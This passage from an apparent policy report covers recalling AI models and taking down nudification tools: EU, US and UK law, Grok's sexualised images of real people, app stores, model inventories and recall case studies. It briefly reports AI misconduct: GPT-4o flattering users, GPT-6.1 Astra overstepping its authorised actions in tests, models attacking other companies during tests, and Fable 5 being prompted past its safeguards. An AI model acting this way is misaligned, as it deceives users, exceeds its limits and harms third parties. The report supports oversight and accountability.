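Neither law gives the Commission an easy case against Hugging Face. The Commission can directly supervise X, which includes Grok, under the DSA because of the platform's size, but Hugging Face is apparently not large enough. Most of the models behind the Spaces also belong to other companies, such as Alibaba. Arcom received less attention but may have a stronger basis to act, because it supervises hosts whose main EU establishment is in France, and Hugging Face has a Paris office. Pharos can pass cases to criminal investigators, but would need an offence that covers the host. By early December, none of the three seems to have taken public action against Hugging Face.

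### The Take It Down Act and Section 230

The United States sets a shorter deadline for removing intimate images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to locate the image, a good-faith statement that the publication was not consensual, and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

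The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. It also covers services that regularly publish such images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Civitai, where members post pictures, clearly seems to qualify. Hugging Face is a less clear case because its users mostly share software and data, but it may qualify because the Act's list of content is open-ended and the company also hosts discussions and images.

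The Act's main limit for model platforms is that it applies only to a "visual depiction". An adapter is a table of numbers, so a platform can delete the nude sample images from the adapter's page, leave the adapter available to everyone, and still comply. The duty also does not clearly apply to an image that a Space shows only to the visitor who requested it, because nobody has published that image on the platform.

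A victim who wanted to sue a platform over the adapter itself would have to overcome Section 230, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. In Zeran v America Online (1997) a federal appeals court applied the section even though the victim had complained to the platform, and other courts have followed that decision. The section does not protect anyone from federal criminal law, so a platform that knowingly distributed child abuse images could not rely on it.

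Section 230 also does not affect intellectual property law, which may help people whose faces others have copied. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which is control over commercial use of one's name and likeness. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether this right counts as intellectual property under Section 230. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in 2021 that it does, in a television presenter's case against Facebook. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has limited the exception to federal intellectual property law since 2007. A claim over an adapter that reproduces a celebrity's likeness could therefore survive in Philadelphia but fail in San Francisco. A private person may struggle in either city to show commercial use.

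Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers what a model generates. A company is not protected for content that it helped to create, even "in part". When the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v Google in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would go beyond choosing or arranging other people's content and so would lack protection, but the Court did not decide the point. When a Space generates an image, the creator could be the visitor who typed the prompt, the Space's author, the model's developer or the platform whose processors made the image. Hugging Face can reasonably argue that it only supplied the computing power, but that argument is weaker if it chooses the model, sets the default prompt or charges for each image.

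### The United Kingdom's rules on tools

The UK's general law for platforms, the Online Safety Act 2023, requires services that carry user content to assess the risk of illegal material and remove it quickly once they know of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine services that fail to comply up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025 rather than comply. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted British rules require the removal of AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, as in the US.

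British ministers have also moved to ban the tools themselves. In December 2025 the government announced an offence of creating or supplying nudification tools, and in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, it said it would introduce the offence through the Crime and Policing Bill. It is unclear whether the offence was in force by December 2026. When the Bill came before Parliament in February 2025, it already contained a similar offence for child abuse images. Making, possessing or supplying an image generator for that purpose would carry up to five years in prison, and the definition included information in electronic form. That wording could cover an adapter with no interface, which the EU ban probably does not cover. If the nudification offence follows the same pattern, a British victim could complain about the file itself. Much would then depend on how prosecutors prove that the maker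 designed a tool for undressing people, since most of the editors that AI Forensics tested were presented as general editors.

### One complaint under EU and US law

Suppose a student finds an adapter named after her on a hosting platform. Its page shows two realistic nude pictures of her that the uploader generated, and another user has built a Space that runs the adapter. She never agreed to any of this, and she reports the adapter, the pictures and the Space at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

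| Item | If EU law applies | If US law applies |
|---|---|---|
| The two nude pictures | The platform must remove them promptly, with no fixed deadline | The platform must remove them by nine o'clock on Wednesday |
| The adapter file | Probably illegal under data protection law, so the platform must act once it knows | No federal duty to remove it, and Section 230 probably blocks a lawsuit against the platform |
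| The Space | Probably illegal under the AI Act ban, so the platform must disable it | No clear duty, and it is uncertain whether Section 230 protects the platform |

In Europe, a woman shown in hosted material without her consent should send the platform the exact address of each item and explain that she is the person shown, that she did not consent, and which laws apply. The platform has to tell her what it decided and give the uploader its reasons. If it refuses to act, she can appeal within the platform, complain to the national DSA regulator or the data protection authority, or go to court. If the platform takes three weeks, she may have trouble proving that this was too long, because there is no fixed deadline.

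In the United States, the platform's deadline for removing the pictures starts only when her request meets the formal conditions. If the platform misses the deadline, the FTC can act, but the Take It Down Act gives her no right to sue the platform. She can sue the uploader for publishing the pictures if she can identify them. To get the adapter removed, she depends on the platform's own rules, and Hugging Face's ban on sexual content made without consent would support her request.

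Suppose the uploader used a coded name and posted no pictures. In Europe, the woman whose face the file reproduces still has a case, but she would have to show that it does so, perhaps by asking someone to run it. In the US, the 48-hour rule does not help her, because there is no picture to remove. Many of the adapters that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face had generic names like this.

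## The duties of application providers

An application provider that runs an adapter file on servers it owns or rents sees every prompt and output, and can switch the feature off for everyone at once. It also knows what the product is for, which makes many decisions easier. A request for a nude picture may be reasonable in a tool for life-drawing classes, but an app that restores family photographs can refuse all such requests without harming its honest users.

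The developer of a downloadable model has none of these advantages. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, observe that such developers, unlike providers of closed models, often have no practical way to monitor, detect or fix what others do with their models. If an application uses a closed model, the model's developer can cut it off even when the application provider does nothing. The developer of an open model cannot do this, so only the application provider, or a company that rents it servers or runs the model for it, can stop the service.

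When an application runs the model on the user's phone, the provider sees no prompts unless the app sends them back, and has to release an update to change anything.

### What the Partnership on AI asks of application providers

The Partnership on AI asks application developers to add filters and output restrictions suited to the product, and to keep testing it after launch. In an image editor, for example, a careful provider would filter both prompts and finished pictures. A prompt filter costs little to run and catches plain requests to undress someone, but users can reword them. A filter on finished pictures works regardless of the wording, but the provider pays to generate images that it then discards.

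Application developers should also monitor how people use the product and respond promptly to reports of misuse. The Partnership wants them to give outsiders a secure way to report incidents and let staff raise concerns internally, possibly with whistleblower protection. It also wants them to consider sending anonymised data to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Providers should respond to violations of their terms with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account, and report severe cases to the authorities.

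The Partnership acknowledges that these measures are expensive for small developers and that monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. Logging every prompt in a chatbot that people consult about their health, for example, would put their privacy at risk. An image-editing app can avoid much of this problem by checking each picture automatically and keeping records only of those it blocks.

None of these measures covers a recall that starts elsewhere, and the Partnership's decommissioning measure leaves out application developers. Even a provider with good monitoring and an incident response process may not know to switch off a harmful feature, because monitoring only reveals harm that occurs in the provider's own product. For example, if a model developer discovers that its model gives dangerously wrong drug doses for children, a pharmacy chatbot built on the model may not have received such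 a question yet, so its logs would show no problem.

The gap therefore matters, especially for open models. A short addition would fix it: application providers should know which models they use, watch for recall notices, and decide in advance who can switch off a feature and how fast.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, and built into his social network X. Its case shows what happens when a provider controls the model, the application and the platform where people use it, rather than building a product on a downloaded model. In late 2025 X users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok in a few words to alter it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that people used it to make images of children undressed and in sexualised positions. She cites the Center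 for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 abusive images of children.

The non-profit AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, according to a Google model's age estimates. "Minimal attire" covers more than nudity, and the figures do not show who had consented. Even so, about half of a random sample of 100 images would have shown people wearing few clothes, so even very basic monitoring by X would have revealed the problem.

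X's first response was a warning to users, which did not change the tool itself. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at the start of January, X's Safety account said anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* says that Musk answered public figures' concerns with laughing emojis.

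Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, three weeks after the start of AI Forensics' sample, Ofcom (2026) reported X's statement that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images. At the peak rate, each hour of delay meant another 7,751 sexualised images.

X and xAI evidently restricted the tool rather than switching it off. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had found Grok still generating sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. A provider that is unsure whether its filter works can disable photo editing until it has tested the filter, though this would annoy people who use the feature harmlessly.

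People could also use Grok in a standalone service outside X. Ofcom could not investigate the images made there because, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains, the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, from October 2026, reports that xAI nevertheless agreed in January to block images of real people in revealing clothes, such as bikinis, on the standalone service. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography there. A provider that offers one model through several products has to fix each of them, including any that regulators cannot investigate.

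Regulators' public pressure affected the tool more than their formal orders did. The European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, but such an order only preserves evidence and leaves the product running. California and the UK's data protection regulator also opened inquiries, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes. By mid-October Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If it finds a breach, it can require specific changes, impose a fine or, in the worst cases, ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers and internet providers cut X off. On 3 December, Vergnolle wrote that the outcome of the Commission's investigation could still shape the future of the Digital Services Act.

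X had the means to act sooner, but such means are of little use if nobody at the company is responsible for using them. Vergnolle argues that X and xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

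### App stores as a second layer

An app store can act when a provider of an app it distributes does not. Apple and Google review apps before publishing them, know who the developers are and take a share of the revenue. The Partnership on AI assigns none of its 15 measures to app stores.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the US watchdog Campaign for Accountability, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for apps that can undress people in photographs. Its *Broken Promises* counted 55 on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* reports that 38 were in both, which makes 64 different apps. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) gives them 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Those figures cover everything the apps do, so they do not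 measure how many people used them to undress someone.

Both stores already had rules against such apps. Google bans apps "that claim to undress people", so a developer can avoid the ban by describing the app differently. Apple's rule is broader and bans overtly sexual material. After the Tech Transparency Project and the broadcaster CNBC contacted them, each company removed more than two dozen apps. Apple said it removed 28, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026).

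Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026) reports that when the Tech Transparency Project looked again in April, nearly 40 per cent of the top results for searches such as "nudify" and "undress" were apps that could alter images of women in this way. Apple's first result for "deepfake" was an advertisement for a face-swapping app. The stores were therefore helping people find the apps, and could have stopped doing so by blocking the search terms and the advertisements. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven. Google's spokesman said that the company investigates violations "when violations of our policies are reported to us". Hugging Face also relies on complaints, which is why so much remains on its platform.

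A search for suspicious names misses apps with innocent ones. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand. Developers market many of these apps as a way to make friends laugh. The researchers could make fake nudes with 109 of the 155, and another 16 blocked only some of their attempts. Apple and Google can run the same test before they approve an app, since a few academics were able to do it by hand for 155 apps.

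Removing an app from a store stops new installations, but people who already have it can usually keep using it, and many services also have a website. The threat of removal can have more effect, because most providers want to stay in the stores. Apple threatened to remove Grok but did not do so, according to Apple World Today. It is unclear whether the threat influenced xAI's changes. A store is also poorly placed to act against a model itself, because it reviews apps and may not know which model each one uses.

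### Which models a product uses

Sometimes the provider does not know either. A developer that recalls a model can name the model and publish its hash. An application provider can act on the notice only if it can tell which of its products use that model or something made from it. It needs an inventory that records, for each feature:

- the exact model file, with its version and hash, and any adapters loaded with it;
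- the models it was made from, back to the original;
- the company that supplied the file or runs it, and whether that company can replace it without notice;
- every place where a copy runs, including users' devices.

Chae and colleagues show why the second item is difficult. They examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but the cards rarely disclosed in any standard way whether other models had shaped the model, for example by generating its training data. The researchers call this undisclosed influence "hidden heritage". A model's name can also mislead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes small models that it trained to imitate its larger ones. These started from existing base models and carry those models' licence terms as well as the MIT licence. A provider that wrote only "DeepSeek" in its inventory could overlook a recall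 of one of those base models.

Suppose a company sells an app that restores old photographs. Its main feature, Restore Pro, runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier uses a file named tf-q4, which someone made by compressing TrueFace, a model for repairing portraits. TrueFace is a fine-tuned version of Aster, an open image model with 12 billion weights. All the names are invented.

Aster's developer discovers that the model readily undresses people in photographs and recalls it. The notice gives the name Aster and the hash of the original file. The company searches its code for "Aster" and finds nothing, because the code mentions only Restore Pro. Comparing hashes also fails, because tf-q4 is a compressed version of Aster. Compression reduced each weight from 16 bits to 4 and the file from 24 gigabytes to about 6, which gave the file a completely different hash. The company could therefore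 honestly but wrongly reply that it does not use the recalled model.

With an inventory, it would have found this:

| Feature | Model file | Made from | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore Pro | tf-q4 | TrueFace, from Aster | Supplier's servers |
| Restore Offline | tf-q4 | TrueFace, from Aster | Users' phones |
| Help chat | A language model from another developer | Original model | Company's own servers |

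A search for Aster in the third column finds two features. Within minutes, the company can stop sending photographs to the supplier. Disabling Restore Offline takes longer, because the company has to release an update through the app stores and wait for people to install it. The help chat can stay on. The company can then ask the supplier for a test copy and try the requests that exposed the fault in Aster. If fine-tuning removed the fault, the company can bring back both features, but the fault may still be there.

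The company can fill in the third column only if its supplier cooperates, so the contract should require the supplier to disclose each file's hash and origins, give notice before replacing a file, and pass on any recall it receives. If the supplier does not know where tf-q4 came from, an identifier embedded in the model's weights might help. The Partnership on AI suggests that developers embed such identifiers, or "fingerprints", though it warns that determined people may be able to remove them. If a supplier can offer neither records nor a fingerprint, the company cannot tell whether any recall applies to its product and has good reason to choose another supplier.

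## What recalling a model can and cannot do

In the Aster example, the developer's recall was only a notice, and the photo company had to switch the model off itself. People also say "recall" when a platform deletes a download page, which may not affect anyone who already has the file.

### Recall and withdrawal in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a recall, which concerns existing use of an AI system, from a withdrawal, which concerns further supply. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a recall as any measure that aims to return a system already "made available to deployers" to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

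Lawmakers adapted both definitions from EU product law, where a recall means getting a product back from its end user. Returning a file achieves little because the sender can keep a copy. The important part of an AI recall is therefore taking the system out of service or disabling it.

The Act's definitions fit open models badly. They depend on a measure's aim, so a notice that everybody ignores is still a recall. The recall definition covers only systems supplied to deployers, which excludes people using AI privately, so a notice to hobbyists would not strictly count. Both definitions cover AI systems rather than models, although another article lets the Commission ask for the recall of a model. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. For models, it makes sense to keep the Act's distinction but drop the limit to deployers,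 so that a recall is a step meant to end the use of a model by anyone who already has it.

By that standard, much of what the Partnership on AI calls recall is withdrawal. Its decommissioning policies "to recall a model" set criteria for when to stop hosting the model or change its licence. Saved copies still work after a platform stops hosting a model, as they did after Civitai's ban. If the platform also runs the model for visitors, switching off that service is a recall for them.

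Deleting a model's page can also unintentionally disrupt programs that already use the model. Many programs download a model from its page whenever someone installs them on a new machine, and they fail until someone changes the address in the code.

A licence change is closer to a recall, because it can aim to stop people from using copies they already have. Whether it binds them depends on the old licence. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, grants expressly irrevocable permission, so stricter terms would apply only to later versions. Even where the developer can end the permission, it has to enforce the change.

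### Rollback, retirement and cancelled releases

A provider can take several other steps that look like a recall to the public.

| Step | People who already use the model | People who want to start |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The recalling party tries to end their use | Usually cannot get the model either |
| Withdrawal | Keep using their copies | Cannot get it from that source |
| Rollback | Receive an earlier version, and the service continues | Receive the earlier version |
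| Retirement | Lose hosted access, usually after notice, but keep any downloads | Have to choose another model |
| Licence change | Are bound only if the old licence allows it | Have to accept the new terms |
| Cancelled release | Do not exist outside the developer's own tests | Never get the model |

A rollback replaces a recalled version of a model with an earlier one. It requires a working copy of the earlier version and control of the machines that run the model. Retiring a model can affect users in the same way as recalling it, but the provider's reason is usually cost or a newer model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days, after many of them complained. If OpenAI had removed the model because it was dangerous, the complaints would have been a poor reason to restore it.

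Standards for managing AI risk also distinguish these steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of large models. A developer can supersede a hosted model with a rollback, but can deactivate a model on someone else's computer only if that person cooperates.

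### How to measure the reach of a recall

The reach of a recall is the share of a model's use that the recall ends. Suppose a share h of all use runs on systems that the recalling party controls. It can switch these off. The remaining share, 1 − h, runs on other people's systems, and a share c of that use ends because the people running it comply. Then:

reach = h + (1 − h)c

If h is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the recalling party itself ends 60 per cent of use. A tenth of the other 40 per cent also stops, which adds 4 points, so the reach is 0.64. If most people run local copies, h might be only 0.05. With c still at 0.1, the reach would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.145.

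| Invented example | h | c | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hosted, few others comply | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Mostly local copies, few holders comply | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| Mostly local copies, most holders comply | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Closed model that only its developer runs | 1 | does not matter | 1 |

The third row shows that a recall of an open model can work well if the people who hold it want to stop using it. The Partnership on AI distinguishes misuse, which is intentional, from reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. A clinic that learns its chatbot gives dangerous drug doses has good reason to comply, whereas someone who downloaded an adapter to make nude pictures of a classmate does not. Recalls are therefore much better suited to dealing with faults in a model than with deliberate abuse of it.

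Reach can therefore overstate how much harm a recall prevents. Suppose that in the first example, people who abuse the model prefer to run it at home, so only 20 per cent of the abuse goes through the hosted service. If none of the other abusers comply, the recall ends 64 per cent of all use but only 20 per cent of the abuse. Some people who lose the hosted service may also download the model and continue.

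The value of h depends on who starts the recall. Suppose that 10 per cent of an open model's use runs on the developer's own service, 50 per cent on a few companies that rent out hosted models, and 40 per cent on people's own computers. The developer alone can end 10 per cent of this use. If the hosting companies all cooperate and 5 per cent of the local use also stops, the recall ends 62 per cent. The developer would gain far more from agreements with those few companies than from persuading thousands of individuals.

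The developer of an open model can only guess at its reach. Nobody seems to have measured h for open models, and c is even harder to determine because the developer doesn't know who holds copies. Gating helps identify only the people who downloaded the model from the official page.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process it later said took about 24 hours.

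OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, so h was 1 for people using the update there. They did not have to do anything, and they kept a working chatbot. The rollback did not undo past conversations, so anyone who had acted on the model's bad advice still faced the consequences. Switching off an image editor likewise does not remove the pictures it has already made.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. On 12 June it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer,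 and access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

This was in effect a recall, and Anthropic called it one when it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The recall was complete, or close to it, because only Anthropic and its cloud partners ran the model.

The recall also went much further than the order required. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so American customers lost the model too. Anthropic could bring Mythos 5 back in stages, starting with a group of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Those customers were few and already vetted. A provider that knows who its users are can limit a recall to some of them.

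The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little, however complete the recall was. But Anthropic wanted its product back, and the government's view is less well documented. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests.

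Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. A developer that controls a model can repair it during a recall and give everyone the repaired version. The developer of an open model can also publish a repaired version, but the old files will still work.

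### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, which had published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, deleted its page there in August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working on new machines. Other users re-uploaded the files, and Longpre and colleagues later found these copies among the year's most downloaded new models.

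Runway's reason for withdrawing the model is unknown, so nobody can say whether it wanted people to stop using the model. The withdrawal was brief, since replacements for the page soon appeared. The model's licence allowed sharing, so re-uploading the model did not breach the licence. The licence also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asked users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But the weights contained nothing that could contact Runway or disable the model, so the clause relied on users' goodwill.

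If Runway had wanted to recall the model fully, it would have needed Hugging Face to block the copies, the hosting companies to stop running the model, and thousands of people to delete their files. By 2024 many of those people had also built derivatives, which would have had to be blocked, shut down and deleted too.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld before release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

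OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra was neither a recall nor a withdrawal, because no customer had the model and it had not entered the supply chain. For a closed model, the difference between holding it back and recalling it later is mostly one of convenience. OpenAI could probably have released Astra and switched it off later, although this would have disrupted customers and the model could have harmed people in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model can no longer prevent all outside use once it publishes the weights. This is a good reason to test open models more thoroughly before release than closed ones with similar abilities.

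### The AI Act's powers over systems and models

The AI Act contains separate recall rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Article 20 covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where relevant, deployers. National authorities can also act, including on formal failures such as a missing registration. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, these failures can lead to a recall if the provider does not fix them in time. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

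For general-purpose models, the power to request a recall belongs to the European Commission. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, though the Commission would have difficulty showing that a recall was necessary without an evaluation.

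The Commission's power to request a recall is stronger than the word "request" suggests. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes recall as the most extreme step in a sequence that begins with requests for information and continues with evaluations. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct.

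Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that also gives providers the procedural protections of the EU's product surveillance law. Under that law, authorities normally have to give a company at least ten working days to respond before they act, except in urgent cases. Anthropic had to comply with the American order immediately, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

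The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The first formal step was a set of information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Mondaq article adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and their training data. A separate group of requests concerned safety and security.

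cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after both admitted that their software had attacked other companies during tests. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with particular incidents. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had requested a recall.

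Those incidents involved models that their developers run themselves, so a recall could reach nearly all use. If the Commission made the same request to the developer of an open model, the developer could only delete its pages, stop its own hosted service and notify its partners. Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission would have to rely on the DSA to make Hugging Face delete re-uploads. Article 93 also does not apply to an adapter made to reproduce one woman's face, because the article covers only general-purpose models, which must be able to perform a wide range of tasks.

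### Recalls of cars and medical software

A product can be recalled without anyone returning it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and delivered the correction over the internet, much as a developer can repair a hosted model. When owners have to visit a garage, many never do. US regulators have long estimated that roughly a quarter of recalled cars go unrepaired, even though carmakers can write to registered owners and the repair is free.

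The recall of airbags made by the supplier Takata is a closer parallel to recalling a base model. The airbags could explode and throw metal at people in the car, and 19 carmakers had to recall tens of millions of them in the United States. One faulty component had spread through many companies' products, as an open model does. But the carmakers had production records showing which cars contained the part, whereas an application provider may not know which model its supplier uses.

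Medical software offers a more encouraging example. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app that works with its insulin pump, because it could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the pump's battery. Patients kept their pumps and installed a corrected app. They had a strong reason to update because the fault threatened their own health.

The comparison with insulin pumps also fails for deepfake adapters. A faulty pump usually harms the person who has it, who therefore wants it repaired, whereas an adapter harms the woman it depicts and its holder thinks it works perfectly. Replacing a pump's app also removes the fault from that device, but one saved copy of a model can be copied until there are thousands again.

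Model developers could copy a practice from medical recalls. To track a recall's progress, the US Food and Drug Administration typically asks the company to report how many customers it notified, how many responded, and how many units they returned or the company corrected. A model developer could publish the share of use it switched off on its own service, how many hosting companies and registered downloaders it contacted, and how many of those confirmed they had stopped hosting or using the model. It would have to say that it cannot count the remaining copies, which could be most of the copies of a popular open model.

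## Setting the conditions for recall in advance

In most of the cases so far, the company decided what to do after the trouble had started. Hugging Face's staff debated GPT-4chan in public while the model was online, and X changed Grok's image tool bit by bit during an international scandal. Partnership on AI wants developers and hosting platforms to set their criteria in advance, including criteria for when to stop supporting a model. It gives no example criteria, so platforms would have to write their own.

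The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, goes into more detail. Its voluntary risk framework calls for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without adding new risks or damaging trust in the organisation. In a companion set of suggested actions, the Playbook, NIST lists five situations in which an organisation may have to bypass or deactivate a system:

- The system reaches the end of its lifetime.
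- Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance thresholds.
- The organisation cannot carry out an adequate fix.
- The feasible fixes would not meet legal or other standards.
- Monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can fix in time.

All of these except the end of a system's lifetime depend on a threshold or a judgement about what is adequate. NIST advises organisations to set decision thresholds and review them regularly, but does not suggest any. Barrett and colleagues give developers of large models the same advice. They quote NIST's view that where severe harms are occurring, deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk.

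NIST also warns against deleting systems indiscriminately, because investigators may need them later. It says a decommissioning policy should cover dependent systems, legal duties to keep data, the move to a replacement, and how long to store the retired model. A platform could follow this advice by blocking an abusive adapter for everyone but keeping a locked copy that police could test. Australia's government standard, *Decommission*, separates retiring a model from decommissioning the whole system around it. The distinction matters for application providers because their products usually contain much more than a model.

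NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and plans to update it after revising the framework. The Playbook's advice suits an organisation that runs its own system, but a platform that hosts millions of other people's files needs shorter rules that staff can apply quickly.

### What a recall clause has to settle

| Part | What it has to settle | What can happen without it |
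|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen before the company acts | Staff argue about whether the case counts |
| Standard of evidence | How much proof is enough | Complaints wait while reviewers ask for more |
| Decision-maker | Who can order the measure, and who stands in for them | Everyone waits for someone senior |
| Deadline | How long each step may take | The harm continues during a long review |
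| Graded measures | Which step comes first, and what leads to the next | The company removes too much or does nothing |
| Notice | Whom to tell, and what they need to know | Application providers keep running the model |
| Appeal | Who looks at the case again, and whether the measure stays in force meanwhile | Nobody corrects mistakes |
| Conditions for return | What has to change before the model comes back | The model returns unchanged, or never |

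### Five kinds of trigger

Recall triggers differ most in how quickly someone can confirm them. Compromised files are the easiest to confirm. An attacker may swap a model's files for altered ones, or hide code in them that runs when someone loads the model. The platform can compare each file's hash with the one the developer published, and scan the files for hidden code. Both checks take minutes and neither requires a judgment about what the model is for, so the platform can automate the block. If the developer uploaded a new version and forgot to update the hash, the block can end the same day.

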